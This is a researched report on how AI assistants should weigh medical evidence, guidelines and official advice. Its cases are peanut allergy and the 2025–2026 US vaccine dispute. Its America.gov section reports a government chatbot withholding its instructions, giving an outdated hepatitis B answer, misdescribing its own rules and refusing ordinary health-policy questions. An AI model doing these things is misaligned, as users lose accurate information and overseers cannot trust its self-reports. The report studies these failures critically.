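GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. A panel makes a strong recommendation when it thinks nearly all informed patients would want the treatment. For example, doctors who suspect bacterial meningitis give antibiotics at once, although no ethical trial could make half the patients wait. The advice can be strong even if the evidence about the exact benefit of speed is weak, because a delay can kill and an unnecessary dose does little harm.

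This combination is common in cardiology. European and US cardiology societies label their strongest recommendations class I and the best evidence level A, rather than using GRADE. Level A normally requires more than one randomised trial or a meta-analysis. *Comparison of cardiac computed tomography recommendations in recent ESC vs. ACC/AHA guidelines* counted the recommendations on this type of heart scan that were available in 2024. In the European guidelines, 18 of 40 recommendations were class I, but only two had level A evidence. In the US guidelines, 18 of 54 were class I, and again only two had level A evidence. So at least 16 of the 18 class I recommendations on each side lacked level A evidence.

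The pattern extends beyond scans. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* covered guidelines from 2013 to 2024. In the weakest areas, which included heart rhythm disorders and valve disease, 3–9% of recommendations had level A evidence. *Assessing the Evidence Behind Guidelines in Cardiothoracic Surgery* examined 717 recommendations in 24 guidelines. The share with level A evidence ranged from none of 35 in a 2025 guideline on removing donor lungs to four of nine (44%) in a 2014 guideline on cancer of the oesophagus. The reviewers had excluded seven other guidelines because they relied on expert opinion, so these figures probably overstate the strength of evidence across the field.

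The other recommendations aren't necessarily wrong. Some concern matters nobody needs to test, and others would be very hard to test. But the figures show that a guideline recommendation isn't always backed by trials, so an assistant should give both the strength of the advice and the certainty of the evidence behind it. It also shouldn't treat labels from different systems as equivalent. *Heart Failure Management in 2023* explains that the European definition of level A requires several randomised trials or meta-analyses, while the US definition also requires them to be of high quality. Two poor trials could apparently be rated A in Europe but lower by a GRADE panel.

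### Dates, retractions and interests

Some medical advice was sound by the standards of its time but has since turned out to be wrong. Researchers call it a medical reversal when a trial overturns a standard practice. A review in the journal *eLife* catalogued nearly 400 of them, and *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) used 395 to test models. The catalogue is good evidence that a practice can be wrong despite long use and official approval. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the practices that trials confirmed, and researchers may be more inclined to test practices they already doubt. An assistant should ask whether anyone has tested the practice at all and, if so, whether that was before or after the guideline appeared.

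A journal can also retract a paper, which means declaring that readers should no longer rely on it. Copies and summaries stay in circulation, and people who read them may never hear of the retraction. The assistant has to search for the paper's current status, because the copy in its prompt may not mention the retraction.

The assistant should check for conflicts of interest by finding out who paid for the study and who sells the treatment. A declared interest is a reason to examine the methods more closely and to prefer independent data where they exist, but it doesn't refute the result. The same search can show whether several organisations that agree have all relied on one review.

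### Credentials and fame

A credential is worth most when it fits the question. Mehmet Oz, a heart surgeon at Columbia University, became famous through a US television programme where he often gave nutrition advice. Christina Korownyk of the University of Alberta and her colleagues checked the programme's advice against published research. According to *Social Medicine*, they found support for 46% of his claims, while over 15% contradicted mainstream medical belief. Nearly 40% fell into neither group. *The three-step persuasion model on YouTube* reports from the same audit that about a third of the recommendations had evidence that was at least somewhat believable. Both figures can be right if the 46% includes support from poor studies.

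A viewer who trusted everything on the programme would have relied on good evidence perhaps a third of the time. The audit can't separate the effect of television from the effect of a surgeon leaving his field, and it didn't include an ordinary family doctor's advice on supplements for comparison. It does show that a real medical degree and an audience of millions were together a poor guide to whether a claim had evidence behind it.

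Fame alone can influence many people's medical decisions. *Biological, psychological and social processes that explain celebrities' influence* gives several examples. After the journalist Katie Couric had a colonoscopy on television in 2000, 400 US endoscopists performed 21% more bowel cancer screenings the next month. Bookings for breast screening rose by 40% in four Australian states after the singer Kylie Minogue's breast cancer diagnosis. Some of those people may have benefited, but their decisions followed a celebrity's experience, which gave them no information about whether screening suited someone of their age and risk.

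The assistant should consider reputation last. If it has found a good systematic review, the fame of the person who mentioned it adds almost nothing. A reputation for being right about similar questions may be worth a little when the assistant has found neither evidence nor a relevant credential.

### Two existing rule sets

Two organisations have already written rules for a similar task, but they judge different things. The National Academy of Medicine's *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media* (2021) is an expert group's advice to social media companies. YouTube sponsored the project but did not pay the members, and its staff attended only the first hour of one private session. Wikipedia's volunteers wrote the other set to decide which sources their own articles may cite for medical claims.

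Under the academy group's three principles, a source should offer information consistent with the best scientific evidence at the time, take steps to reduce conflicts of interest and bias, and disclose its limitations, conflicts and errors. These principles concern method, but to apply them to thousands of organisations, the group relied instead on institutional standing. It suggested that platforms initially presume accredited hospitals and universities, established journals and government bodies to be credible, because outsiders already vet or oversee them. The group judged only the organisations and left the content of their posts for a separate assessment.

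The group acknowledged that this shortcut is weak, calling a source's credibility "at most, an indicator of information quality". Accreditors check whether a hospital treats patients properly, not whether its posts about diet are accurate. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were slow to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. For these reasons, the group opposed a numerical score and a "credible" label, and preferred that platforms describe what kind of organisation a source is. Its presumption in favour of government looks weaker now. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC*, the public can no longer assume that the CDC and the main professional bodies agree. The 2021 principles also left out companies and individuals, including individual doctors, which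 the National Academy of Medicine's *Identifying credible sources of health information in social media phase 2* later addressed.

The July 2024 version of Wikipedia's medical sourcing guideline begins with the type of document. It tells editors to cite systematic reviews, other review articles, textbooks and the guidelines of recognised expert bodies, and normally to avoid single studies. Wiki Education's *Poor medical sources*, a training page for new editors, states that nearly all papers in medical journals are unsuitable, even those by top researchers in top journals. One reason is that striking results often fail when researchers repeat the work. The guideline cites scientists at the drug company Amgen who could confirm only six of 53 prominent studies. Those were mostly laboratory studies, so the figure should not be applied to large trials.

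This is closer to judging by method, since a review by unknown researchers outranks a single experiment by a Nobel laureate. But editors still rely on institutional standing to decide which journals are reputable and which bodies count as major. The guideline names several such bodies, including the CDC and the World Health Organization. It also states that medical guidelines "do not always correspond to best evidence", and that when they don't, editors should keep them and explain how the scientific literature differs.

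The television surgeon falls outside the academy's 2021 scope because he is an individual. Wikipedia's rules, however, would not let an editor cite his programme for a medical fact, however qualified the surgeon is. The editor would have to find a literature review instead.

For an assistant, Wikipedia's order seems the better default, because it leads to the evidence sooner and doesn't depend on an organisation's general good conduct. Wikipedia also bars editors from rejecting a meta-analysis because they personally object to which studies it included or who funded it. That rule makes sense for anonymous volunteers who might be arguing for a cause, but it fits a model less obviously. A model could, in principle, find a real flaw in a review and should be able to mention it. Whether it should overrule the review depends on how well it can appraise evidence, which researchers have tested.

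### Peanuts for babies, 2000 to 2017

The history of advice on infant peanut allergy shows how the procedure works when every respectable source is wrong. In 2000, US paediatricians advised against giving peanuts to high-risk children before the age of three. EBSCO, a publisher of research databases, traces this advice to a statement in the journal *Pediatrics* that August. *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* describes similar advice from the UK Department of Health in 1998 for infants with a family history of allergy.

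This advice rested on the claim that high-risk babies who avoid peanuts until age three develop fewer peanut allergies than those who eat them earlier. No trial had compared the two approaches, so the certainty of the evidence was very low. The advice looked reliable in every other respect, since it came from specialists in the right field and national bodies in two countries agreed. But their agreement added little because neither body had trial evidence.

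A careful adviser in 2000 should have told the parents of a high-risk baby that national experts recommended waiting until age three to introduce peanuts, as a precaution, and that nobody had tested whether waiting prevents allergy. She should not have recommended introducing them earlier, because there was no good evidence for that either and a severe reaction can kill. The procedure would therefore have led her to pass on wrong advice, but with low confidence, so the parents could more easily have dropped it when better evidence arrived.

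By 2008, studies had repeatedly failed to show that cutting out foods prevents allergies to them. The US withdrew its recommendation that year, and Britain followed in 2009. Withdrawing the advice didn't amount to recommending early peanuts, so from then on an adviser should have told parents that there was no good reason to delay peanuts and that nobody knew whether giving them early would help. According to *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States*, a US expert panel still offered no strategy for preventing peanut allergy in 2010 because there were no definitive studies.

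One strong hint was that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in the UK as among children of similar ancestry in Israel, where babies usually start on peanut foods at about seven months. Under GRADE, observational evidence like this starts at low certainty. A tenfold difference is large enough to raise the rating, but families in the two countries differ in many ways besides peanut consumption, so the rating probably should have stayed at low, though the evidence was a good reason to run a trial.

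Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015) reported the LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy) trial in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*. They enrolled 640 babies aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both, excluding those who reacted strongly to a skin prick with peanut extract. They randomly assigned the babies either to eat peanut foods several times a week or to avoid them until the age of five. The table gives the share of children with peanut allergy at five. The last column, the number needed to treat, is how many babies would have to eat peanuts to prevent one case of the allergy. That column and the combined figures come from *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*, a 2015 statement by a group of allergy experts.

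| Skin test at entry | Avoided peanuts | Ate peanuts | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction (530 children) | 13.7% | 1.9% | 11.8 (3.4 to 20.3) | 8.5 |
| Mild reaction (98 children) | 35.3% | 10.6% | 24.7 (4.9 to 43.3) | 4 |
| Both groups | 17.2% | 3.2% | 14 | 7.1 |

LEAP is a randomised trial, so its evidence starts with a high rating. Parents knew which group their child was in, which can bias a trial. This matters less here because the researchers diagnosed nearly all the children by feeding them peanut under supervision, using a disguised placebo for any child who seemed likely to react. Only ten families left the trial. It took place at a single site, and its wide confidence intervals mean the benefit could be much smaller or larger than the estimate. No peanut manufacturer took part in the design or analysis,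 although one sold the researchers its snack at a discount. A rating of moderate or high seems right for babies like those in the trial.

For other babies the evidence is indirect and the rating should be lower. An adviser asked about a baby without eczema or egg allergy should look to studies such as the EAT trial, which tested early introduction of six foods in 1,303 breastfed infants from the general UK population. *Defining the window of opportunity and target populations to prevent peanut allergy* describes the trial.

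When the LEAP trial appeared in February 2015, no US guideline recommended giving babies peanuts early. A careful adviser should still have told the parents of a baby with severe eczema that a good trial had found about 80% less peanut allergy among babies who ate peanuts regularly, and that official advice did not yet reflect this. She should also have told them to see a doctor about a skin test before the first taste. The trial had excluded babies who reacted strongly to that test, but seven of the babies assigned to eat peanuts still reacted to their first supervised dose. Wikipedia's rules would have allowed much the same answer, since editors may mention a large trial with a surprising result if they describe it as a single study.

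The experts' consensus statement followed later in 2015. In 2017 the US panel changed its guideline to recommend peanut foods from as early as four to six months for babies with severe eczema or egg allergy, after considering allergy testing. From then on, an adviser could cite both the guideline and the trial. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* (2026) still treats LEAP as the turning point.

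The adviser in 2000 and the adviser in 2017 would have given nearly opposite advice, though both would have been repeating the recommendations of respected US experts. A model's training data probably includes both recommendations, along with leaflets and forum posts that nobody corrected. Without the date and the trial, the model has little basis for choosing between them except how often each appears.

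### Can models grade evidence?

Published tests suggest that models do parts of this procedure poorly, though nearly all the tests used models that developers have since replaced. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about their findings. Each question asked whether the treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether there were too few data. The best model, DeepSeek V3, chose the reviewers' answer 62.4% of the time. Accuracy fell as the evidence became less certain, which is when careful reading is most needed, and the researchers concluded that all the models gave too much weight to low-quality findings. The models were at a slight disadvantage because they often received only a study's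 abstract.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. Accuracy was about 90% on structured guideline recommendations and 60–70% on Cochrane reviews and guidelines written as ordinary prose. Each doubling of a review's citations was associated with about 30% higher odds of a correct answer, equivalent to a rise in accuracy from 60% to about 66%. Well-cited reviews may have clearer results. The models may also have seen those reviews' conclusions more often in training, in which case part of their accuracy comes from how well known a review is.

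Other researchers have tested models on one component of GRADE, the risk of bias in a single trial. In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, an early model showed only slight to fair agreement with Cochrane's reviewers. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), models matched Cochrane's overall judgement in 57.5% or 70% of cases, depending on which version of the question they answered. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, agreement between the best human pairs was about 80%, and ChatGPT-4o scored clearly below them but above some other pairs. These results are older than their publication dates suggest. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu) appeared in September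 2026 but reports a study run between December 2024 and February 2025.

The most pessimistic result comes from Tayebi Arasteh, who asked 22 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) to assign one of four grades to the evidence behind short medical claims. Six could not give a usable answer without examples. The median accuracy of the others was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A simple statistical classifier that used the models' internal activations got 47% right. But a classifier that only counted words in the claims did even better, so the activations probably reflected how people phrase strong and weak claims, not knowledge of the grades that was missing from the models' answers.

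The test's labels may also understate how good the models are. Most of the graded claims came from single randomised trials, which the study ranked against each other by quality. It labelled the bottom group "very low", although GRADE would start all of them at high. About three quarters of the claims labelled "high" were about reversed practices, and the label was the grade each practice seemed to deserve before a trial overturned it. A model that had learned of the reversal and answered "low" would have been marked wrong. So the study is decent evidence that these models cannot guess a grade from one sentence, which a human expert might not manage either, but it is little guide to how a model would do if given the trial report. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) attempts a more realistic test, in which ten models must find the evidence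 relevant to a patient and match the strength of their conclusions to its certainty.

Until tests show otherwise, an assistant should use a published GRADE rating where one exists instead of making its own. When it has to make its own, it should give its reasons, such as "one small trial, in men only", so that a user or a doctor can check them. It can mention a flaw it finds in a review, but it usually should not overrule the review for that alone.

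An assistant should search to find out whether a paper has been retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 161 high-profile retracted articles, giving them the title and abstract but no internet access. The models wrongly classed 82%, 84% and 88% of them as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong. Given only titles and abstracts, they raised 28 false alarms among 34,070 sound articles. So a model's claim from memory that a paper has been retracted is worth checking, but its assurance that a paper has not been retracted is almost worthless.

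## When official bodies disagree with each other or with the evidence

In the peanut case, official bodies agreed, and an adviser only had to notice that their advice had little evidence behind it. Advising is harder when official bodies contradict each other, or when an agency abandons a conclusion that good evidence supports. Both have happened in the United States since late 2025, in disputes over whether vaccines cause autism and whether every newborn should get a hepatitis B vaccine. An assistant that looks up the official advice on either question can find several answers, some from the same agency.

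### The US vaccine dispute

The CDC publishes the national schedule of recommended vaccines. It normally acts on votes of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts. In June 2025, the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members and chose replacements.

On 19 November 2025, the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. The page had stated for years that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC now called this "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but with an asterisk and a footnote saying that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. A retrieval program could therefore extract either of two opposite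 statements from the same page.

In December, the new panel voted to end the recommendation, in place since 1991, that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. The CDC adopted the change on 16 December. According to KFF Health News' *CDC makes it official, drops newborn hepatitis B vaccine recommendation*, the agency advised women who had tested negative for the virus to ask a health care provider whether their babies should get a first dose within 24 hours. It still recommended the dose for babies whose mothers had tested positive.

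On 5 January 2026, the CDC cut the childhood schedule from 17 routine recommendations to 11, this time without a panel vote. According to PBS News' *Judge blocks RFK Jr. from scaling back childhood vaccine recommendations*, the vaccines that lost their broad recommendation were those against flu, rotavirus, hepatitis A, hepatitis B, some forms of meningitis and RSV, a virus that infects the lungs.

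The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for US children's doctors, was already suing Kennedy over earlier changes to COVID-19 vaccine advice. The AAP and several other medical groups extended the lawsuit to cover the new changes. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 panel members and every vote the new panel had taken. The American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026), a statement by the groups that brought the case, notes that the ruling reversed the December change on hepatitis B.

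Murphy found that the government had probably broken the rules for making such decisions. Groom Law Group's *Court stays the updated childhood vaccine recommendations* quotes him as calling the failure to consult the panel "an abandonment of the technical knowledge and expertise embodied by that committee". He also found that Kennedy had replaced the panel's members without the usual screening. He did not rule on whether the vaccines are safe or useful. Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026) explains that the order, which is preliminary, means that the medical groups are likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm if the changes took effect in the meantime.

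The AAP publishes its own schedule, which still recommends a hepatitis B dose for every newborn. Public Health Communications Collaborative's *What to Know About Changes to Federal Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) tells local health workers to treat this schedule as the most current and accurate until the courts decide. According to KFF's *The Court's Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes* (2026), 30 states had announced by March that they would no longer use CDC recommendations as their benchmark for some or all childhood vaccines. Five of those states had Republican governors.

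An appeals court heard the case on 6 October 2026. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that the government is contesting only the block on the 13 appointments. It did not appeal against the suspension of the January schedule or of the panel's votes. Siri, in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, points out that both suspensions would survive even if the government won. Siri is a lawyer who sides with critics of vaccines and regrets this outcome, which makes his reading more credible.

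*Las tasas de vacunación de los recién nacidos contra la hepatitis B* (Chatlani, 2026) reported in late November that the December change was still on hold. More changes could follow. *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* (Jaxen, 2026) reports that the CDC has asked for nominations to a new panel and that the next meeting is due in February 2027. Jaxen also writes that officials missed a deadline for new childhood vaccine recommendations, set by an executive order in August. He is a Kennedy partisan, but these dates are easy to check.

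### What studies show about autism and the birth dose

The fear that vaccines cause autism comes largely from a 1998 paper about 12 children, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010. Researchers have since looked for a link in much larger groups. In one Danish study of 657,461 children, the rate of autism among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was 0.93 times the rate among those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). An increase of more than about 2% would be hard to reconcile with those data.

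The CDC's new text concerns infant vaccines, but children usually get the measles vaccine after their first birthday, and there is less evidence on some of the earlier vaccines. In 2012, a US expert committee found too little research to decide whether the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough causes autism. But in 2025, Danish researchers studied 1.2 million children and found no increase in autism among those whose early vaccines had contained more aluminium, an ingredient in several of them. That December, a World Health Organization committee reviewed the research again and found no causal link.

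These studies are observational, so each could have missed something, but they are large and their results are consistent. The CDC is right that they have not ruled out every possible effect, but no study could. By that standard, nobody could say that bread does not cause autism. An assistant can accurately tell a parent that researchers have looked hard for a link and have not found one.

The evidence on hepatitis B is more complicated because the dispute is about timing. The virus can pass from mother to baby during birth. HealthDay's *Fewer Newborns Are Getting The Hepatitis B Shot At Birth* (2026) cites CDC figures that infected babies who get no prompt protection have a 90% risk of lifelong infection, and that roughly one in four of those who develop one eventually die of liver disease.

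Chatlani cites a study by CDC researchers which found that reported acute cases among people under 19 fell by 99% between 1990 and 2019. This is strong evidence for vaccinating children, but weaker evidence for doing it on the first day of life. The US was also vaccinating older babies during those years, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of first-day vaccination from the effect of vaccinating later.

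Kennedy has attacked the vaccine on different grounds. According to New Hampshire Bulletin's *In Concord, RFK Jr. renews attack on hep B vaccine* (2026), he claimed in October that its risks are unknown because nobody had run a randomised placebo-controlled trial before regulators licensed it. The article cites University of Minnesota experts who point to such a trial from 1980, with 1,083 participants, so his claim is wrong about this family of vaccines. But that trial enrolled adults and tested an earlier version made from blood plasma, so it is only indirect evidence about today's vaccine in newborns.

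The CDC's stated reason for the December change was that screening pregnant women is highly reliable. According to Chatlani, Nina Masters, a researcher at the health data company Truveta, replied that some women are never tested and that the test sometimes fails. In a study reported by HealthDay, Masters and her colleagues estimated that about one in ten pregnancies had no recorded test, which would amount to about 360,000 births a year. More than 640 of those babies probably have mothers who carry the virus without knowing it.

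The same study found that the share of newborns vaccinated within a day fell from about 80% in 2020–2022 to 65.6% in the first half of 2026. If the 640 babies get the vaccine at the same rate as everyone else, the number who miss it has risen from about 130 a year to about 220. Not all of those who miss it would catch the virus. The decline began in 2023, so the December vote cannot be its only cause.

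A baby whose mother has a reliable negative result gains much less from a dose on the first day, but still gains something, because other people in the household may carry the virus. Godoy (2025) describes a hepatitis specialist who thinks she probably caught the virus as a newborn from the grandparents who looked after her. Health officials can accept all these findings and still choose a different policy. In the UK, babies normally get their first dose at eight weeks, and only those at higher risk get one at birth.

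The December vote partly reflected a judgement about values. KFF's *ACIP vote drives online engagement about hepatitis B vaccine* describes it as a shift in how the panel weighs protecting the population against individual parents' choice. That doesn't make the decision well founded. HealthDay reports that the panel presented no data to support the change, and the US misses more infected mothers than a country with better screening would. But an assistant would be wrong to call the December advice simply false, because it is a recommendation rather than a factual finding.

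### How America.gov handled both questions

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that promises answers only from official government sources. It runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company. The next day, Gounder (2026), a doctor and medical correspondent for CBS News, published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. She had asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found both correct and incorrect answers.

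When sources conflict, the chatbot favours the agency that runs the programme, and then the newest official page, according to its own description. This is a sensible rule for most government business. If two pages give different passport fees, the department that issues passports is more likely to have the right one, and a new fee replaces an old one.

Gounder found an error in the hepatitis B answer, and it is easy to see how the rule could produce one:

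1. The CDC runs the vaccine schedule, so the rule selects the CDC. This already excludes the federal court, the states and the AAP.
2. The CDC documents of December 2025 and January 2026 are newer than the recommendation they replaced, so the rule selects them.
3. They tell a mother with a negative test to decide with her provider, so this becomes the answer.
4. The court suspended those documents in March, which put the older recommendation back in force. Nothing in the rule would lead the chatbot to check for this.

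The rule assumes that the newest document is the valid one, but a court order can make an old document valid again without anyone publishing a new one. Journalists make the same mistake. HealthDay's article from 30 November presents the December advice as what families "now" hear, and four sentences later reports that a judge blocked the January schedule. A chatbot that retrieved only the first passage would repeat the mistake, and the article's very recent date would make the advice look current.

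This explanation relies on the chatbot's description of its own rule, and models often describe their own workings inaccurately. The actual instructions are hidden, and the chatbot refused to share them. For *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, Lotz (2026) asked the government agency responsible about the chatbot's guardrails and did not get an immediate reply.

On whether vaccines cause autism, the rule again selects the CDC's newest page, but no court has suspended that page, so checking its legal status would not help. Moynihan, in *America.gov*, reports that the political scientist Dan Drezner asked the chatbot this question and did not get a useful answer. Moynihan blames the CDC for no longer providing reliable information on the subject. A better way to choose among official documents, which the chatbot needed on hepatitis B, would not be enough here, because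 the chatbot needed to be able to look beyond those documents.

Kennedy said on the day of the launch that AI can offer patients a second opinion better informed than any doctor's. Gounder notes that America.gov's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy himself runs. A parent who reads the CDC page and then asks the America.gov chatbot has consulted the same source twice.

Restricting the US government's chatbot to official sources works well where the official record is sound. On its first day, the chatbot contradicted President Trump about the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it also used the government's own price data to reject his claim about record inflation. Moynihan found the chatbot basically reliable when he tried it, but he expects it to get worse as the administration changes the pages it relies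 on.

The government's AI chatbot began refusing to discuss the election, and The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* found that the refusals extended to health policy. When first asked how many people would lose Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, the chatbot cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034. The next day it declined to give estimates.

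The magazine's headline presents this as deliberate, which is plausible but unproven. Lotz found that colleagues in different places got different answers on the same morning, and that some of the refusals had disappeared by the time her article came out. Experts told her the causes could include chance, differences between the two underlying models, and stored answers that the site reuses for up to two hours. These reports are about politics and benefits and do not retest the vaccine answers. But they show that a single test describes such a system only at that moment, so testers should record the time and repeat each question.

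### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and neither company ties its general assistant to government sources. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks its Claude models to match their confidence to the evidence and accepts that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts. It asks for balance on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. The constitution also tells Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites.

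The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more emphasis on presenting several views. By default, the assistant should be objective, describe the significant positions fairly, give each one attention in proportion to its support, and acknowledge when a position lacks support. The Model Spec also treats web pages and attached files as untrusted, in the sense that instructions inside them, even on a CDC page, carry no authority. This rule doesn't settle how far the assistant should trust the information on that page.

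On autism, the two documents lead to much the same answer. Claude should say plainly that good studies have found no link. ChatGPT may spend more words on the CDC's position but should make clear how little evidence supports it. The answers could differ more on hepatitis B, because a model has to decide whether this is a clear question of fact or a dispute about values, and it is partly both. Neither document ranks health agencies or explains what to do when a court has suspended an agency's advice, so developers who want consistent answers need a more specific rule.

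### Agency, evidence or disagreement

One option is to follow the responsible agency. Agencies have legal duties, access to data nobody else has, and staff who work on one question for years. They can correct themselves in public, and voters can eventually replace the people in charge. An AI company has none of this accountability. Models also grade evidence poorly, as the previous section reported, so a model that overrules an agency may well be wrong. If every assistant reached its own conclusion, two parents in the same hospital might get different advice for no good reason.

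This policy does better on hepatitis B than America.gov did, if the assistant checks which recommendation is current. The assistant would then tell an American parent that the federal government again recommends a dose for every newborn. But in January the assistant would have given the opposite answer, although the evidence was the same. On autism, the policy would have the assistant repeat a claim that misleads parents.

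The policy's supporters could reply that an agency deserves deference only while it follows its own procedures. This is a good reply, because an agency's standing is informative mainly because of the procedures behind it. Murphy found that the government had probably skipped those procedures when it changed the schedule, so by that standard the January schedule deserved little deference from the start. But then someone has to judge whether a procedure was sound, and the assistant is no longer just following the agency.

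Following the evidence avoids these reversals. The Danish data did not change when the CDC rewrote its page, so an assistant that relied on the data would have given the same answer about autism in October and December 2025. The probability calculation from earlier in the report supports the same approach. Kennedy promoted the idea of a link for years before he took office, so a page from his department would quite probably cast doubt on vaccines whether or not they cause autism. The page is therefore weak evidence that they do. A new trial or large new study could be stronger evidence, and an assistant should read it whoever published it.

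The policy is less useful on hepatitis B. Evidence can show roughly how many babies would miss protection under each version of the advice, but it cannot establish how much weight to give parental choice or whether a parent's insurer will pay. An answer presented as following only the evidence here would probably contain the model's own undisclosed value judgements.

The remaining option is to report the disagreement and let the user decide. This respects the user's judgement and prepares her for the conflicting advice she will hear anyway. A mother who has read that every newborn needs the vaccine, and then meets a nurse who calls it optional, may trust the assistant less if it never mentioned the dispute. An answer that reports the disagreement also stays more accurate when the advice changes again.

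Reporting the disagreement works fairly well for hepatitis B, but it can confuse parents. In Infobae's *Ni siquiera dos tercios de los recién nacidos en Estados Unidos reciben* (2026), Demetre Daskalakis, a former CDC official who co-wrote the study on falling vaccination, argues that confusion leads parents to do nothing. A newborn whose parents do nothing misses the dose. For autism, reporting only the disagreement would be worse. Presenting the CDC's page and the research as competing opinions would create false balance, because many readers would conclude that the question is open.

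Falling trust in the CDC might seem like a reason to choose one of the other two policies over following the agency. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info* describes a survey of 2,205 US adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. Trust in the CDC's advice fell from 75% in 2022 to about 50% in 2025. Over the same period, trust fell from 80% to 66% for state health agencies and from 82% to 70% for local officials. In November 2026, KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care Could Shape Public* still described public confidence in federal health agencies as low.

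But these surveys measure reputation, which is the weakest authority signal. People may have lost trust in the CDC because of its mistakes during the pandemic, because of Kennedy, or because of false claims about it, and the percentages don't separate these reasons. An assistant should not become less confident in a CDC finding because fewer people trust the agency. It can reasonably infer from the surveys that "the CDC recommends it" will not persuade about half of American adults, so it should also explain the reason for the advice.

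The AAP's standing needs the same scrutiny. *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*, an article from the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, points out that the AAP receives money from several vaccine makers. The group is suing the AAP, so it has its own motives for raising this, but the funding is still a reason to look for evidence from people the companies don't pay. Such evidence is easy to find on autism, because researchers in other countries with public health registers have reached the same conclusion as the AAP.

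Each policy suits a different kind of statement. The assistant should rely on evidence for what is true and on the responsible authority for what is legally in force. Where bodies recommend different things, it should report who recommends what and why. Much of the trouble in the vaccine case came from treating these as one question about "the official position".

### A procedure for conflicting official advice

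When official bodies disagree, the assistant's main step is to check whether each claim is a finding, a recommendation or a policy, as described in the previous section. It can then proceed as follows.

The assistant should answer the factual part of a question from the evidence, deciding what the studies support before it considers which agencies agree. If an agency contradicts the studies, the assistant should look for the agency's reason and for any new data. If the agency's only reason is that nobody has ruled out an effect, the assistant should keep its answer. It can mention the agency's position and briefly explain why it doesn't change the conclusion.

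The assistant should list the recommendations, noting who made each one, for which patients, in which country and since when. It should also check whether the bodies disagree about the facts or about what matters most, and whether each body followed its usual procedure. Advice from bodies outside the dispute is also useful. An agency in another country, for example, has no stake in an American lawsuit, although its advice may reflect different conditions, such as better screening.

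**Assistants should check legal force separately.** A federal vaccine recommendation does not oblige any parent to vaccinate a child, but it does have legal effects. The CDC's schedules determine which vaccines insurers must cover at no cost, and they affect coverage under Medicaid and the federal programme that supplies vaccines for children (Medical Economics, 2026). States decide which vaccines children need to attend school. In New Hampshire, a legislator cited the December change as a reason to drop the state's hepatitis B requirement. Her bill passed the House, but the Senate chose to study it further, so the federal change did not alter the state's requirement (New Hampshire Bulletin).

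**An assistant should search for what happened to a document after its publication.** A search for "hepatitis B vaccine recommendation" may return only the December announcement. Adding words such as "court", "suspended", "withdrawn" or "appeal" makes the assistant more likely to find the March order. It should give the date of the latest status it found, because an appeals ruling or a new panel could change that status within days.

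For the hepatitis B dose at birth, the second and fourth steps produce the following list, as of late November 2026.

| Who | Where | Position | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, earlier recommendation | US | A dose for every newborn | 1991, and in force again since 16 March 2026 |
| CDC, December version | US | If the mother tests negative, parents decide with a provider | 16 December 2025, suspended since 16 March 2026 |
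| AAP | US | A dose for every newborn | Kept in its 2026 schedule |
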